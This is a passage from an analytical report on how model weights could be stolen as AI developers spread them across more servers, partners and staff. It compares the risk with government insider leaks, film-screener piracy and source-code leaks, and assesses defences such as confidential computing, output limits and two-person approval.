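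The undercount is potentially much larger. Herbig used public sources and writes that there are undoubtedly more cases, some secret and some undiscovered. An earlier edition of the study, quoted by History News Network, states that classified government records contain cases missing from the public list. Discovery can also take decades, so the count for 1990 to 2015 will probably grow. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, for example, but her case became public only in 2013. A smaller error makes the count too high, because about a quarter of the offenders from 1990 to 2015 were caught before they had passed anything on.

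At 0.5 per million, a group of 500 people would have a 0.025% chance of producing a new offender each year. The layered example used 0.002% per person, or 20 per million, which is 40 times higher. Even Grimes's lowest estimate, based on the NSA, is about eight times the rate in the table. If only one offender in ten ever becomes public, the true rate is 5 per million and the yearly chance for 500 people is 0.25%.

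Dean's forecast is much further away. It puts 0.5% of privileged staff as compromised at any moment, which is 5,000 per million. If 0.5 per million cleared people turned each year and stayed hidden for ten years, about 5 per million would be active at any moment, a thousandth of Dean's figure. If only one in ten cases is known, the total would be about 50 per million, a hundredth of Dean's figure.

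Most of that gap probably comes from who is in each group. The 4 million include mechanics, clerks and young soldiers who handle little that a foreign government would pay for. Foreign intelligence services would concentrate on the few hundred people at an AI company who can access the weights, as the Soviet Union did with people on the Manhattan Project. The long-run rate is therefore better treated as a low starting point for the risk to weights than as an estimate of it.

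Whether more people mean more risk also depends on how offenders begin. Among those who started after 1990, 60% volunteered and 40% were recruited. Foreign services recruited three-fifths of that 40%, or about a quarter of all offenders in the period, and family or friends recruited the rest. Volunteers can come from anyone with access, so their number should rise roughly with the size of that group. A foreign service chooses whom to approach, so giving fewer people access may not reduce the number it recruits.

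A list of cleared people also leaves out some offenders. In the period after 1990, 43% of offenders held no clearance when they began. Across all three periods, 62 offenders started without a clearance, and 21 of them worked with an accomplice who had access. Gwendolyn Myers, for instance, never had access to classified information, but for three decades she copied out and delivered secrets that her husband brought home from the State Department. Cases like hers add little to the count of people who can take a file, because each depended on someone who could. Only five of the 62 stole classified information outright.

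### What changed afterward

In August 2013, two months after the first stories based on Snowden's files, Alexander said that the NSA would cut its system administrators by about 90%, mainly by automating their work. That would have left roughly 100 people with the kind of access Snowden had. No public evidence shows that the NSA carried out the plan.

The best available evidence is a 2016 audit by the Defense Department's inspector general. The NSA had drawn up 40 measures against insiders, called Secure-the-Net, and the audit examined seven. FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) reports that the NSA had at least partly implemented all seven. But the audit found that the overall effort "did not fully meet the intent" of reducing the risk from insiders (quoted in C4ISRNET, 2017), and the NSA had failed to reduce the number of privileged users, who can maintain, configure and operate its systems.

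According to Motherboard, the NSA removed the special access of some users and had them reapply over the next three months, but could not tell the auditors how many privileged users it had before or after, or how many it had removed. Schneier, in *NSA Insider Security Post-Snowden*, quotes the journalist Marcy Wheeler, who noted that the NSA also lacked solid records of who could use removable media such as USB drives. Without the user counts, the NSA could not have shown that the number of privileged users had fallen. This doesn't prove that the 90% cut in system administrators failed, because privileged users are a larger group.

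The auditors also found that the NSA did not consistently lock its server racks and had not yet extended two-factor authentication to all high-risk users, Packet Storm reports. Two years later, the NSA's own inspector general still judged that its networks were not secure enough, according to *NSA Watchdog* (Ackerman, 2018).

Meanwhile, another contractor, Harold Martin, had been taking material home. The FBI arrested him in August 2016, and prosecutors said agents had seized about 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified, that he had gathered over some 20 years. During three of those years, the NSA had been tightening its defenses against insiders.

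Agencies across the government also reviewed who still needed a clearance. Aftergood (2015) reports that the number of cleared people fell by more than 635,000, or 12.3%, in the year to October 2014. Only about 164,000 of that reduction were people with access to secrets. The rest, roughly three quarters, would have needed further approval to get a file they could leak.

The longer-term trend at the Defense Department, where most people with clearances work, is even less encouraging. These figures, in millions, come from the *Personnel Vetting Quarterly Progress Update, FY24 Q2* (2024) by the Performance Accountability Council, which coordinates background checks.

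| Fiscal year | Eligible, with access | Eligible, without access | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 2.50 | 2.10 | 4.60 |
| 2015 | 2.20 | 1.50 | 3.70 |
| 2017 | 2.28 | 1.21 | 3.49 |
| Early 2024 | 2.45 | 2.84 | 5.29 |

The number of people with access fell by 12% in two years and then almost returned to its starting level, while the total passed its old peak. Both numbers have kept growing since, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026), which attributes the rise to military and police hiring. Its figures include people who have left their jobs but remain eligible, and exclude the NSA and three other intelligence agencies. A cut in access may therefore need repeating every few years, because each new project gives managers a reason to let people back in.

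After the Teixeira leak, the Air National Guard disciplined 15 people for failing to stop him, and some lost their jobs, according to MPR News' *The Air National Guard disciplines 15 members* (2023). It also relieved the commander of the intelligence wing and reassigned the unit's mission. The Air Force listed new controls on access to classified data. Punishing supervisors gives others a reason to report a colleague early, but it could equally lead them to write less down.

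The government has also replaced the investigations it repeated every few years for cleared people with automated checks of public and official records. The old reinvestigations ended almost completely in June 2026. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) rates progress on managing risk as "Poor" because improvements to these checks are late. An early version probably already covered Teixeira while he was posting. Such checks can turn up an arrest, but they don't show that a technician is reading intelligence unrelated to his job.

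### Was broad access to blame?

Broad access made the leaks possible. Manning needed reports about the area around her base but could read cables from embassies all over the world. Teixeira kept the network running, which did not require him to read the intelligence on it. With narrower permissions, each could have taken far less.

The number of people with access only partly explains these leaks. Manning was one of at least half a million SIPRNet users and Snowden one of about 1,000 administrators, yet Snowden took about twice as many files. If the Defense Department had removed 90% of SIPRNet's users, at least 50,000 would have remained, surely including Manning, an intelligence analyst in Iraq. A limit on bulk downloads would have stopped Manning's method for every user, and a properly enforced ban on writing to discs would have made the files much harder to carry out.

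Tightly held secrets have also leaked, often for longer. John Walker, a Navy radioman who worked with codes, spied for 20 years. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 17 years, during which she became the Defense Intelligence Agency's top analyst on the country. Aldrich Ames, who led the CIA's counterintelligence work on the Soviet Union, betrayed the agency's agents there to Moscow. Each belonged to a small group that colleagues had particular reason to trust. A short access list would have kept Manning or Teixeira from most of what they took, but Walker, Montes and Ames would have been on it.

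These examples show that even a small group needs monitoring. They don't show that small groups are as risky as large ones, because thousands of secrets are held by groups of about 50 people, and the examples leave out the ones that stayed safe. Cutting access from 1,000 people to 50 lowers the risk by a factor of 20 at best. A system that detects and stops 95% of attempts to copy the file would reduce successful thefts by the same factor without removing anyone's access.

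### How weights differ from documents

Manning's quarter of a million cables took up about 1.6 gigabytes, enough to fill three compact discs. The two-terabyte example model is more than a thousand times larger and would need about 2,900 discs. Writing on a notepad, as Laatsch did, or typing, as Teixeira did, would not work for a model that size. Memorizing would not work either, though ten of Herbig's 62 offenders without clearances relied on it, and Gwendolyn Myers's husband memorized material at work when he did not take notes.

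A leaker can also stop at any point and still have useful documents, but part of a model may be of little use to a thief. A defender who interrupts the theft halfway may therefore have lost very little, unless the thief can come back for the rest.

But size does not stop someone who can attach a drive. Martin gathered 50 terabytes of data, 25 times the size of the example model, although this took him years.

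The larger difference is that intelligence analysts have to read documents to do their jobs, while few jobs at an AI company require reading the weights. Each cut in analysts' access risks hiding the report that would have prevented an attack, which is why agencies had opened their networks after 2001. An AI company can therefore give fewer people access with less harm to its work than the NSA or the Army could.

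Administrators are the exception, because their work on storage and servers can give them access to the files. Of the three leakers, Snowden therefore most closely resembles someone who could steal weights. The NSA could not count how many people had his kind of access.

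## What do leaked film screeners and source code show about wide distribution?

Film studios send copies called screeners to the thousands of people who vote for the Oscars and other awards, often long before the public can watch the film at home. Because these people are on a list, a studio knows more about who holds its copies than the NSA knew about its administrators. According to the BBC's *How the Oscars became high season for film piracy*, screeners usually carry watermarks and an occasional on-screen message telling viewers not to copy or share the film. Each screener is a complete copy held by someone who doesn't work for the studio, so the closest equivalent for model weights is a copy on a customer's premises.

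### Twenty years of Oscar leaks

Andy Baio, a former chief technology officer of the fundraising site Kickstarter, has tracked online leaks of Oscar-nominated films back to 2003. By 2012 his spreadsheet covered 310 films, according to Silicon Florist (2012). The table lists the figures that other sites have reported from his spreadsheet.

| Awards year | Nominated films leaked as screeners | Nominated films online from any source |
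|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 81% or 89%, depending on the account | Not reported |
| 2010 | 41% (14 of 34) | Not reported |
| 2011 | 38% | 66% in high quality |
| 2015 | About a third | 94% (34 of 36) in some form |
| 2021 | Under 10% (three films) | 100% in high quality |
| 2022 | About 9% (three films) | 88% in high quality |

The accounts differ most on the early years. Centives' *Pirates Watch Oscar Nominated Movies At A Higher Quality Than Those Voting* (2015) gives 81% for 2003, while Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD* (2015) gives 89%. The piracy news site TorrentFreak, in *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed*, says that screeners of every nominee leaked. The accounts may use different totals, since studios don't send voters a screener of every nominated film. Some counts also stop on the day of the nominations and others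 run closer to the ceremony, so small differences between years mean little.

Such errors are far too small to explain the fall in screener leaks, but the films still reached the internet. In 2012, 92% of the nominees were available as high-quality copies, and Baio concluded that the studios had "won the battle and lost the war", as Boing Boing (2012) reported. By 2015, 44% of the nominees had leaked in high quality from a source other than a screener or retail copy, according to candlerblog's *Pirating the 2015 Oscars* (2015). Many of these copies looked better than the DVDs sent to voters.

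The delay between a film's release and its leak also rose and fell over the years. SlashFilm's *Fewer Oscar Screeners Leaked Online This Year Than EVER Before* gives a median of 21 days in 2010, up from 11 the year before. According to *Torrenting the Oscars 2016* (August, 2016), the median had dropped to nine days by 2016. It fell sharply again after 2020, because pirates can copy a film on the day it appears on a streaming service.

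### How many pirated films came from insiders?

Screeners are only one way for a film to leak from inside the industry. In 2003, Byers, Cranor and colleagues tried to measure all of them in *Analysis of Security Vulnerabilities in the Movie Production and Distribution Process*. They studied 312 films that had been in the US box office top 50 at some point between January 2002 and June 2003, excluding those that had opened abroad first and a few with missing data.

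They searched a website where volunteers list pirated films and found 183 of the 312. They then downloaded a small part of each copy they could get, about 5% of the film on average, and asked people to look for signs of where it came from. This gave them 285 usable samples. A sample counted as an insider leak if it met any one of these conditions:

- It appeared before the film reached cinemas.
- It was visibly unfinished, for example with a microphone hanging into many shots.
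- It carried text or marks from the industry.
- It combined a good recording of the screen with sound taken directly from the projector, and appeared before the DVD.
- It came from a DVD or videotape that was not yet on sale.

By this test, 220 of the 285 samples, or 77%, came from insiders. Only 5% of the films already out on DVD had first appeared on the website after the DVD went on sale, so customers copying their own discs were a minor source of new leaks.

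Byers and colleagues use "insider" very broadly, though, to include everyone who handles a film before the final customer, so a shop assistant or projectionist counts the same as a film editor or award voter. An equally broad count for model weights would include the technicians who replace drives and the drivers who deliver servers.

The 77% could be wrong in either direction. Pirates often remove a studio's marks before posting a film, which would hide some insider leaks. But the website usually left out poor copies, many of which are filmed in cinemas, so insiders probably supplied less than 77% of all pirated copies. Some leaks attributed to insiders could also have come from customers who bought a disc from a shop that sold it early. We can't calculate a risk per person from this figure, because nobody counted the insiders who handled the films without leaking them.

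### What studios changed

Marks on a copy can help investigators trace a leak to its source. In June 2003 an unfinished version of *The Hulk* appeared online two weeks before the film opened. An employee of an advertising firm had given a tape to a friend, who gave it to Kerry Gonzalez. Gonzalez blacked out the security marks before posting the film, but Byers and colleagues report that the studio identified the source from what was left of them. The FBI traced the upload through Gonzalez's internet provider, and he pleaded guilty to copyright infringement.

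The following year, investigators traced leaked screeners to Carmine Caridi, an actor and Oscar voter who had been sending his copies to an acquaintance in Illinois. The Academy expelled Caridi, and prosecutors charged the acquaintance.

A mark identifies the copy but not necessarily the person who leaked it. In 2015, watermarks on a pirated copy of *The Hateful Eight* led to the office of a film company's co-chief executive, according to The Conversation's *Piracy and Hollywood* (2016). But Hive-CM8, the group that posted the film, said it got its copy "from a guy on the street", Fortune (2015) reported. The disc could have passed through several people in between. Pirates have also learned to remove some hidden marks, according to IBTimes UK's *Internet piracy party season strikes again with latest Oscars movies leaked online*.

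Studios also tried to control the copies more tightly, with mixed results. Byers and colleagues list eight films that studios reportedly protected at early screenings with measures such as metal detectors and guards with night-vision goggles. Four of the eight still appeared online within about a week of opening. Securing the voters' copies also did not help much while another group held better ones. Disney sent voters two other films on videotape instead of DVD, and those screeners do not seem to have leaked, but DVD copies of both films appeared about a month before the discs went on sale, probably from the factory or a distributor.

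The Academy stopped allowing screener discs after the 2021 awards and moved its voters to online viewing. Techdirt's *The Oscars Ends DVD Screeners For Reasons Other Than Piracy* (2020) quotes pirates who had already used an online screener account and called its copy protection "a joke". In December 2021 a screener of *Drive My Car* leaked with a sales company's watermark visible throughout. TorrentFreak's *Screener of Japan’s Oscar Contender “Drive My Car” Leaks Online* says this was apparently the first leak since the Academy went fully digital.

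So online viewing did not stop screener leaks, and it can't explain most of their fall, because the share of nominees that leaked as screeners had already dropped by about half by 2010, while voters were still receiving discs. Shorter waits for home viewing can't explain much of that early drop either. For decades studios kept films in cinemas for at least 90 days, and this began to change only shortly before the pandemic (Michigan Public, 2026). Marks and prosecutions fit the timing better. But pirates were also finding other good copies, and *Pirating the 2011 Oscars*, on kottke.org, points out that nobody needs to leak a screener when the retail DVD is already out.

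The later drop, from about a third of nominees to under a tenth, happened while several things were changing at once. More than half of the films nominated in 2022 had premiered on a streaming service. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Screener Leaks Drop to New Low as Release Windows Shorten* (2021) attributes the drop mainly to shorter release windows and streaming premieres. This is surely right for films that any subscriber could copy on the first day.

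Action against a single pirate group may also have reduced screener leaks. They almost stopped in late 2022, around the time authorities acted against EVO, a group known for leaking screeners. Then, in January 2025, another group posted screeners of two Oscar nominees within minutes of each other, according to TorrentFreak's *Pirates Surprise as Oscar-Nominated Movie Screeners Leak Online Again* (2025).

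### Windows and its hundreds of readers

Source code is the text programmers write to create a program. Like model weights, it is valuable mainly because outsiders don't have it. On February 12, 2004, parts of the source code of Microsoft's Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 operating systems appeared online. Microsoft estimated that they made up about 15% of the Windows code.

Journalists soon traced the Windows 2000 files to Mainsoft, a partner whose tools helped Windows programs run on Unix systems. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004) reported that the 30,915 files had apparently come from a Linux computer that Mainsoft used for development. The Register's *MS partner fingered in Windows code leak, Linux box implicated* reported that a file left behind by a crash pointed to a particular machine. The code dated from July 2000, so the copy was more than three years old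 when it leaked.

The evidence tracing the leaked Windows source code to Mainsoft, a Microsoft partner, is good but not conclusive. Fontana (2004), in *Source code leak linked to Microsoft partner*, quotes a security expert who found three references to Mainsoft in the Windows 2000 code but none in the Windows NT code. The expert also warned that someone could have inserted the name to mislead investigators. Mainsoft said it was cooperating with the investigation but would not confirm that the files were its own.

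Many others could read the Windows code by then. Microsoft had offered access to 2,300 organizations, and about 150 accepted, according to *Microsoft Offers Source Code to 2,300 Parties*. Computerworld's *Microsoft finds inspiration in freeware world* mentions about 125 universities and 15 governments and international bodies. More than 200 individual experts also had access, according to a Microsoft announcement that pbokelly (2004) reproduced. Microsoft (2004) said the leak came from neither its sharing programs nor a breach of its own network.

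Unlike Mainsoft, the licensees in those programs could browse and search the code only on Microsoft's secured website, according to Galli (2004) in *Microsoft Stands by Its Code*. Internet News' *Microsoft Shares Source Code With MVPs* adds that they logged in with a smart card and did not download the code to their own machines. Mainsoft had a "unique" license from 1994, before the sharing programs existed, and the leaked copy came from an unsecured machine.

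Roughly 350 organizations and individuals could read the code on the website without a known leak, while the code apparently leaked from one company that had its own copy. A single leak can't prove that the website explains the difference. A reader could have photographed the screen or copied the code page by page, though that would have been slow. But the case suggests that the number of people who can keep the files matters more than the number who can read them.

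Sun Microsystems, a Microsoft competitor, did let its licensees download the source code of its Solaris operating system. *Microsoft Code in Captivity* (Galli, 2004) reports that Sun charged hundreds of universities $100 each and had 50 commercial licensees. Solaris is a weak comparison, though, because a thief had little to gain from code that was so easy to get, and a leak might not have made the news.

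### An employee, a spy and a packaging mistake

In February 2018 someone posted the source code of iBoot, the program that starts an iPhone, on GitHub. Motherboard reported that a low-level Apple employee had taken the code in 2016 and given it to a small group of friends who studied the iPhone's security. The friends meant to keep it to themselves, but a copy spread further. Apple has not published how many employees could read iBoot, but one was enough to leak it. Apple then had no control over how many people held a copy.

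F5, which makes equipment that manages traffic on company networks, disclosed in October 2025 that hackers working for a state had kept long-term access to its systems and downloaded files from the one where it develops its main product. The files included some source code and information about flaws that F5 had not yet made public. F5 had discovered the intrusion in August. Because the hackers took the files from F5's own systems, the theft belongs with the shared systems in the layered formula, and having fewer customers or licensees would not have prevented it.

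In 2026, Anthropic accidentally published Claude Code's source through a packaging mistake, with no thief or untrustworthy recipient involved. Access lists don't protect against such a mistake, because the company itself sends the file to people who are not on them.

### More recipients, or more careless ones?

Baio's counts allow a rough estimate of the risk per screener, assuming that every Academy voter received a copy of every film sent out and that each copy leaked independently. The Academy had nearly 6,000 voting members around 2010 and about 9,500 in 2022. In 2010, studios sent out screeners of 30 nominees and 14 films leaked, which implies a chance of about one in 9,500 per copy. In 2022, 9% of the nominees leaked, which implies about one in 100,000. Counting copies sent to voters for other awards would lower both figures.

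The number of voters therefore rose by more than half while the number of leaked films fell by nearly four-fifths, so the number of recipients did not determine the risk by itself. It could still have mattered. At the 2022 leak rate per recipient, sending each film to 100 people instead of 9,500 would have cut its chance of leaking from 9% to about 0.1%.

But the leaks were not independent. Hive-CM8 reportedly planned to post a batch of 40 films, and in January 2020 six screeners appeared within about a day, according to The Next Web's *Oscar-nominated ‘1917’ leaks in massive screener dump* (2020). One careless voter can lose a whole season's films at once. If 14 films leak, 14 of the 6,000 voters may each have lost one, which is about one voter in 430, or a single voter may have lost a stack of discs. We can't tell which happened from the number of leaked films alone.

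A longer list of recipients usually includes more careless people, unless the sender can tell who they are. Suppose that one person in 1,000 will let a copy leak. A list of 6,000 people then has a 99.8% chance of including at least one such person. Cutting the list to 600 lowers that chance to 45%, and so does making each of the 6,000 a tenth as likely to do so. A studio can't choose who votes for the Oscars, so it has to make each voter less likely to let a copy leak, but a developer can usually do that and also give fewer people access.

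Carelessness can also give far more people access than the official number of recipients suggests. In August 2025, several unreleased films appeared on pirate sites after people in the industry had put them on the video service Vimeo, where anyone could watch them. TorrentFreak's *‘Leaked’ Prerelease Films Were Shared on Vimeo by Industry Insiders* found versions of one film that had been on a post-production company's account since 2024. The makers of another film thought they had shared it privately with a few people.

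Partners can add the same kind of shared risk to films as to model weights. In August 2024, unfinished episodes of several Netflix series leaked after attackers broke into one of Netflix's production partners, according to Heise's *Data leak*. Even if Netflix had sent each series to very few companies, it could still have lost several at once, because the same company held them all.

The effect of the number of copies is hard to separate from demand. A popular film goes to more people, and more pirates want it. Among the studios with at least five films in the study by Byers and colleagues, nine earned an average of $48 million or more per film, and about two-thirds of their films were on the pirate website. The other six averaged $25 million or less, and about half of their films were there. Part of the difference may be that the website's volunteers took more trouble over famous titles.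 American University Library's *Website reveals widespread movie screener piracy* describes a similar pattern among screeners, in which *The Hobbit* and *Lincoln* leaked but niche films did not.

Demand for a film can also rise without wider distribution. Pirate downloads of *Sinners* tripled after it received 16 Oscar nominations, according to TorrentFreak's *The Oscar Surge*. This figure counts downloads rather than new leaks, but a piracy group that wants an audience has more reason to seek out a widely discussed film.

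A proper test would compare equally popular films sent to different numbers of people, counting the copies that stayed safe as well as those that leaked, but nobody appears to have done this. The film and source code leaks are consistent with each extra holder adding some risk, but they are much better evidence that the risk per holder varies enormously. Mainsoft's unsecured computer apparently led to more damage than hundreds of people reading the same code through a controlled website.

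### How weights differ from films and code

Like model weights, film screeners can have many holders and can be copied digitally without loss of quality. Pirates also accept some loss in exchange for a smaller file. In 2003 they typically compressed a 4.7-gigabyte film into one or more 700-megabyte files, much as a thief might compress a model. Watermarks can help trace leaks of both, although the one in the model Miqu did not stop a customer's employee from leaking it.

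However, a studio has to let voters see the film, and even perfect encryption can't stop a voter from filming the screen. A serving node sends users only the model's answers and never has to show them the model's weights. Similarly, hundreds of millions of people used Windows without receiving its source code.

A small part of source code can also be useful by itself, unlike most fragments of a model. Within days of the Windows leak, Microsoft was investigating an attack on Internet Explorer that someone had reportedly found by studying the code. The newest version of the browser already had a fix.

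Studios could also make screeners less attractive to pirates by releasing films for home viewing sooner. To remove the reason to steal its weights in the same way, an AI developer would have to publish them.

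## Which protections keep risk from growing with the fleet?

Since users need only a model's answers, a developer can in principle add servers, sites and partners without giving each one a way to copy the weights. Better protection of the master store would lower total risk by about the same amount whether the fleet had twenty sites or two hundred. To keep total risk from rising as the fleet grows, the developer has to reduce the risk that each additional site, node or person adds.

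### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing aims to stop a hosting partner's administrators from reading the weights on a running server. The model runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that the machine's operator can't read. The weights typically reach it in five steps:

1. The server starts, and its processor records a fingerprint of the software it has loaded.
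2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that comes from its maker. The accelerator supplies a signed report of its own.
3. The developer's key server checks that both signatures trace back to the makers and that the fingerprint matches software the developer has approved.
4. If everything matches, the key server sends the key that unlocks the weights, encrypted so that only this environment can open it.
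5. The approved software decrypts the weights inside the environment and runs the model.

The signing and checking are called attestation. A partner's administrator who changes the software also changes the fingerprint, so the key never arrives.

Attestation identifies the software but can't show that it has no flaws like those Oligo found in serving programs. RAND therefore makes it a condition that the environment run only audited, signed code that has no way to output the weights. Its other conditions are that the key never exist outside the environment and that the environment resist physical attack, which the versions for GPUs did not do in 2024.

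### What the hardware covers and costs

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work on a server with Intel processors and eight Nvidia B200 accelerators, with its protected mode on and off. Protected mode encrypts data moving between the processors and accelerators and from one accelerator to another. It slowed responses to requests by 1 to 3% when the serving software was well configured and by 30 to 40% when the software used standard settings. Training slowed by 10 to 13%.

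Most of the avoidable slowdown came from sending the accelerator many small commands, each of which took about 12 microseconds longer with protection on. A test program that sent 181 commands per step took 2.4 times as long. When it sent them as one prepared batch, it took 4% longer.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, but they explain what causes the slowdown in enough detail for others to check. A 2% slowdown would cost little compared with losing a model, but for a company with Anthropic's reported computing bill of $5.6 billion a quarter, it would still come to roughly $110 million a quarter if all of that computing served users.

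The tests did not measure attestation, startup or traffic between servers, so they do not cover large models that run across several servers, such as the two-terabyte example model, which would not fit uncompressed on the test machine. Loading may also be slower. Data reached each accelerator at about 10 gigabytes per second, so loading the 805 gigabytes of DeepSeek-V4-Pro across all eight would take at least ten seconds.

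*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from an industry task force, notes that commercial accelerators also differ in what they protect. A fleet that mixes Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD hardware may have strong protection on some machines and little on others, and a thief can choose which to attack.

Even on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the accelerator depends on the processor beside it because the protected program on the processor holds all the privileges needed to configure the accelerator, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). The paper also finds that joining the two gives attackers more places to attack. If someone breaks the processor's protection, the accelerator's may fail too.

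### Physical attacks and a new shared cause

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix broke it. Their attack, *TEE.fail*, uses a device placed between a server's processor and its memory. The chips encrypt what they send to memory, but they encrypt repeated data in a predictable way, so someone who watches the traffic can work out some of the data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers recovered secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the attestation keys of fully updated machines.

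An attacker who steals an attestation key can forge the signed report in step 2. The developer's key server could then send an unprotected machine the key to the weights. SecurityWeek notes that the same attestation keys let an attacker bypass Nvidia's protection for accelerators, although the attack itself touches only the processor's memory.

The attacker needs physical access to a server, but the equipment cost less than $1,000, according to CyberInsider. That is within the budget RAND assumes for amateur attackers, though the attack requires more skill than amateurs have. Intel (2025) said it still considers such physical attacks outside the scope of its protection, and SC Media reports that neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Confidential computing on this hardware therefore protects much better against a partner's remote administrators than against a technician who can open the machine.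 CloakLM, which scatters the weights in accelerator memory, would not help against a forged report.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers exploited a flaw in how the chip decrypts its firmware to run code on its security processor, then read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is an older design, and the result does not show that newer chips have the same flaw. But there have been many such findings. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk lists attacks on these systems in 2023, 2024 and 2025, including HyperTheft, which extracted model weights.

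A developer that relies on confidential computing everywhere therefore replaces many separate risks from partners with one from a few chip makers. That can still be worthwhile. If five partners join the invented fleet, each with two sites, shared systems with a 2% chance of theft a year, and 100 people with access, total exposure rises from 5.0% to 15.8%. If confidential computing then cuts the risk from the partners' systems and staff to a tenth, but adds a 0.5% chance a year that a hardware flaw exposes the weights, total exposure is 7.5%. This calculation leaves the risk from each building unchanged, since much of it is physical. The added risk from hardware flaws would be the same with fifty partners.

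Using two chip makers reduces this shared risk only if a thief has to defeat both. Suppose each maker's hardware has a 1% chance a year of a usable flaw. If half the fleet used one maker's hardware and half the other's, the chance that some copies were exposed would be about 2%. If both makers' hardware protected every copy, the chance would be about 0.01%, assuming their flaws were independent. Thiergart and colleagues apply this idea to links between sites, requiring two encryption devices in series from different suppliers.

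### Limits on how much data can leave

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a system in a given time. It works even if nobody notices the intruder, as long as the intruder can't change it. RAND therefore recommends enforcing the limit in hardware at SL4, for instance with cables that can carry only a little data. It suggests, for example, that all the connections out of a protected setup carry no more than 5% of the weights' size in a year.

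For the two-terabyte model, that is 100 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need five years to send out even a 4-bit copy. But that is only about 3 kilobytes per second, which is very little for a public service. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. At that rate, one protected setup could serve about 9,000 users a day. RAND also advises treating a model as at least ten times smaller than it is in memory, because thieves can compress it and part of a model may be useful. Following that advice would cut the number to about 900.

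Separate limits for each site add up, just as limits on single servers do. If each of twenty sites has its own 5% limit, a thief who controls all of them can send out the 4-bit copy in three months. A single limit for the whole fleet would prevent this, but it would have to leave room for legitimate traffic. Brown and colleagues assume a service with 100 million daily users, who would receive a total of about three terabytes of text a day, which is larger than the example model. A worldwide limit therefore can't make theft impossible without shutting out customers.

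This helps explain a heated dispute among the experts RAND interviewed. Some called output limits an extremely useful protection that need not get in the way of legitimate work. Others thought them ineffective and very harmful to such work. The first group's argument is strong when applied to research machines, which can often return a short table of results, but the second group's is stronger when applied to a popular public service.

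Developers can still make the limits much tighter. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from those that assemble pictures and sound, so that the link out of the language model's servers only has to carry text. They also cite Greenblatt's proposal to compress the answers before they leave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written-out reasoning, which users often don't need. A serving site also needs a fast connection only for incoming data, because it receives new weights and sends out text.

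A thief who stays within the limit has to hide pieces of the weights in normal-looking traffic. Checking that answers match what the model should have produced can help detect this, as Rinberg and colleagues proposed in 2025.

### Interfaces that never hand over the file

Limits on staff access work in a similar way. For SL3, RAND describes three ways to let staff use the weights without copying them. Staff can call a small set of functions that the security team has checked, run their own programs on a machine with limited output, or work freely in a room with no outside connections and no devices going in or out.

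The checks on the functions have to be strict. Even a function that returns only one weight at a time could leak a trillion weights if someone calls it a trillion times. RAND also warns that popular software for debugging and for studying how models work gives full access to the weights, so adopting these interfaces means rebuilding tools that researchers like.

Limits for each person can also allow too much output in total. RAND suggests giving each approved researcher a gigabyte of output a month and capping the number of such accounts at, for example, 50. Someone who used all 50 accounts fully could take out 600 gigabytes in a year, more than a 4-bit copy of the example model. RAND's other suggestion, a combined limit of 1% of the weights' size a year, would allow only 20 gigabytes. The combined limit is safer because it doesn't rise when the company hires.

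These interfaces could greatly reduce the risk from additional staff. In the layered example, 500 people with access contributed 1.0 percentage point of exposure. Suppose 480 of them could use only a restricted interface, and this made each one a twentieth as likely to steal the weights. The whole group would then contribute about 0.09 points, and doubling the 480 would add only about 0.05.

### When two people have to agree

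RAND also recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of security, should approve making a full copy of the weights, for instance to open a new site. Each approval covers a fixed number of copies, which gives the company a record of where its weights are.

Two-person approval works much better in a small group. The table uses Dean's assumption that 0.5% of privileged staff are secretly compromised, and treats each person's chance of being compromised as independent of the others'.

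| People who can approve | Chance that at least one is compromised | Chance that at least two are |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 0.4% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.6% |
| 200 | 63% | 26% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

Requiring a second signature cuts the risk by a factor of more than 20 when the company has 20 approvers. If it has 1,000, at least two are probably compromised, though they may work for different countries and not know about each other. An outsider who steals two approvers' logins doesn't need an accomplice. The rule also fails if approvers agree to everything or if one person can use an emergency override.

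RAND's main measures become much stricter from one level to the next.

| | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | A few central locations, on machines used only for sensitive work | Setups physically separate from other systems | A completely isolated network, or sealed hardware |
| Output limit | For example, 1% of the weights' size a year, where staff can run any program | For example, 5% a year for each protected setup, enforced by hardware | 50 gigabytes a month from the isolated network |
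| Approval | Two people for code changes | Also a waiting period, such as 24 hours | Also, nobody works with the system alone |
| Confidential computing | Not required | Required when available | Weights used in public service never leave sealed devices |
| Independent layers of defense | Two | Four | Eight |

The waiting period gives colleagues time to notice a malicious change that someone submits and approves overnight. The sealed devices at SL5 would answer requests but would have no function that outputs the weights. RAND knew of no such device in 2024 and judged SL5 unachievable at the time.

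At SL3, RAND also recommends that no third-party service have access to the weights, so a developer whose partners can read them does not fully meet that benchmark, however few employees it has. For SL4, RAND suspects that a standard cloud service would not be enough, though a more specialized one might be.

### An isolated network for the most dangerous models

The SL5 Task Force's March 2026 draft, by Thiergart and colleagues, sets out more detailed requirements for SL5. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as those involving buildings and chips.

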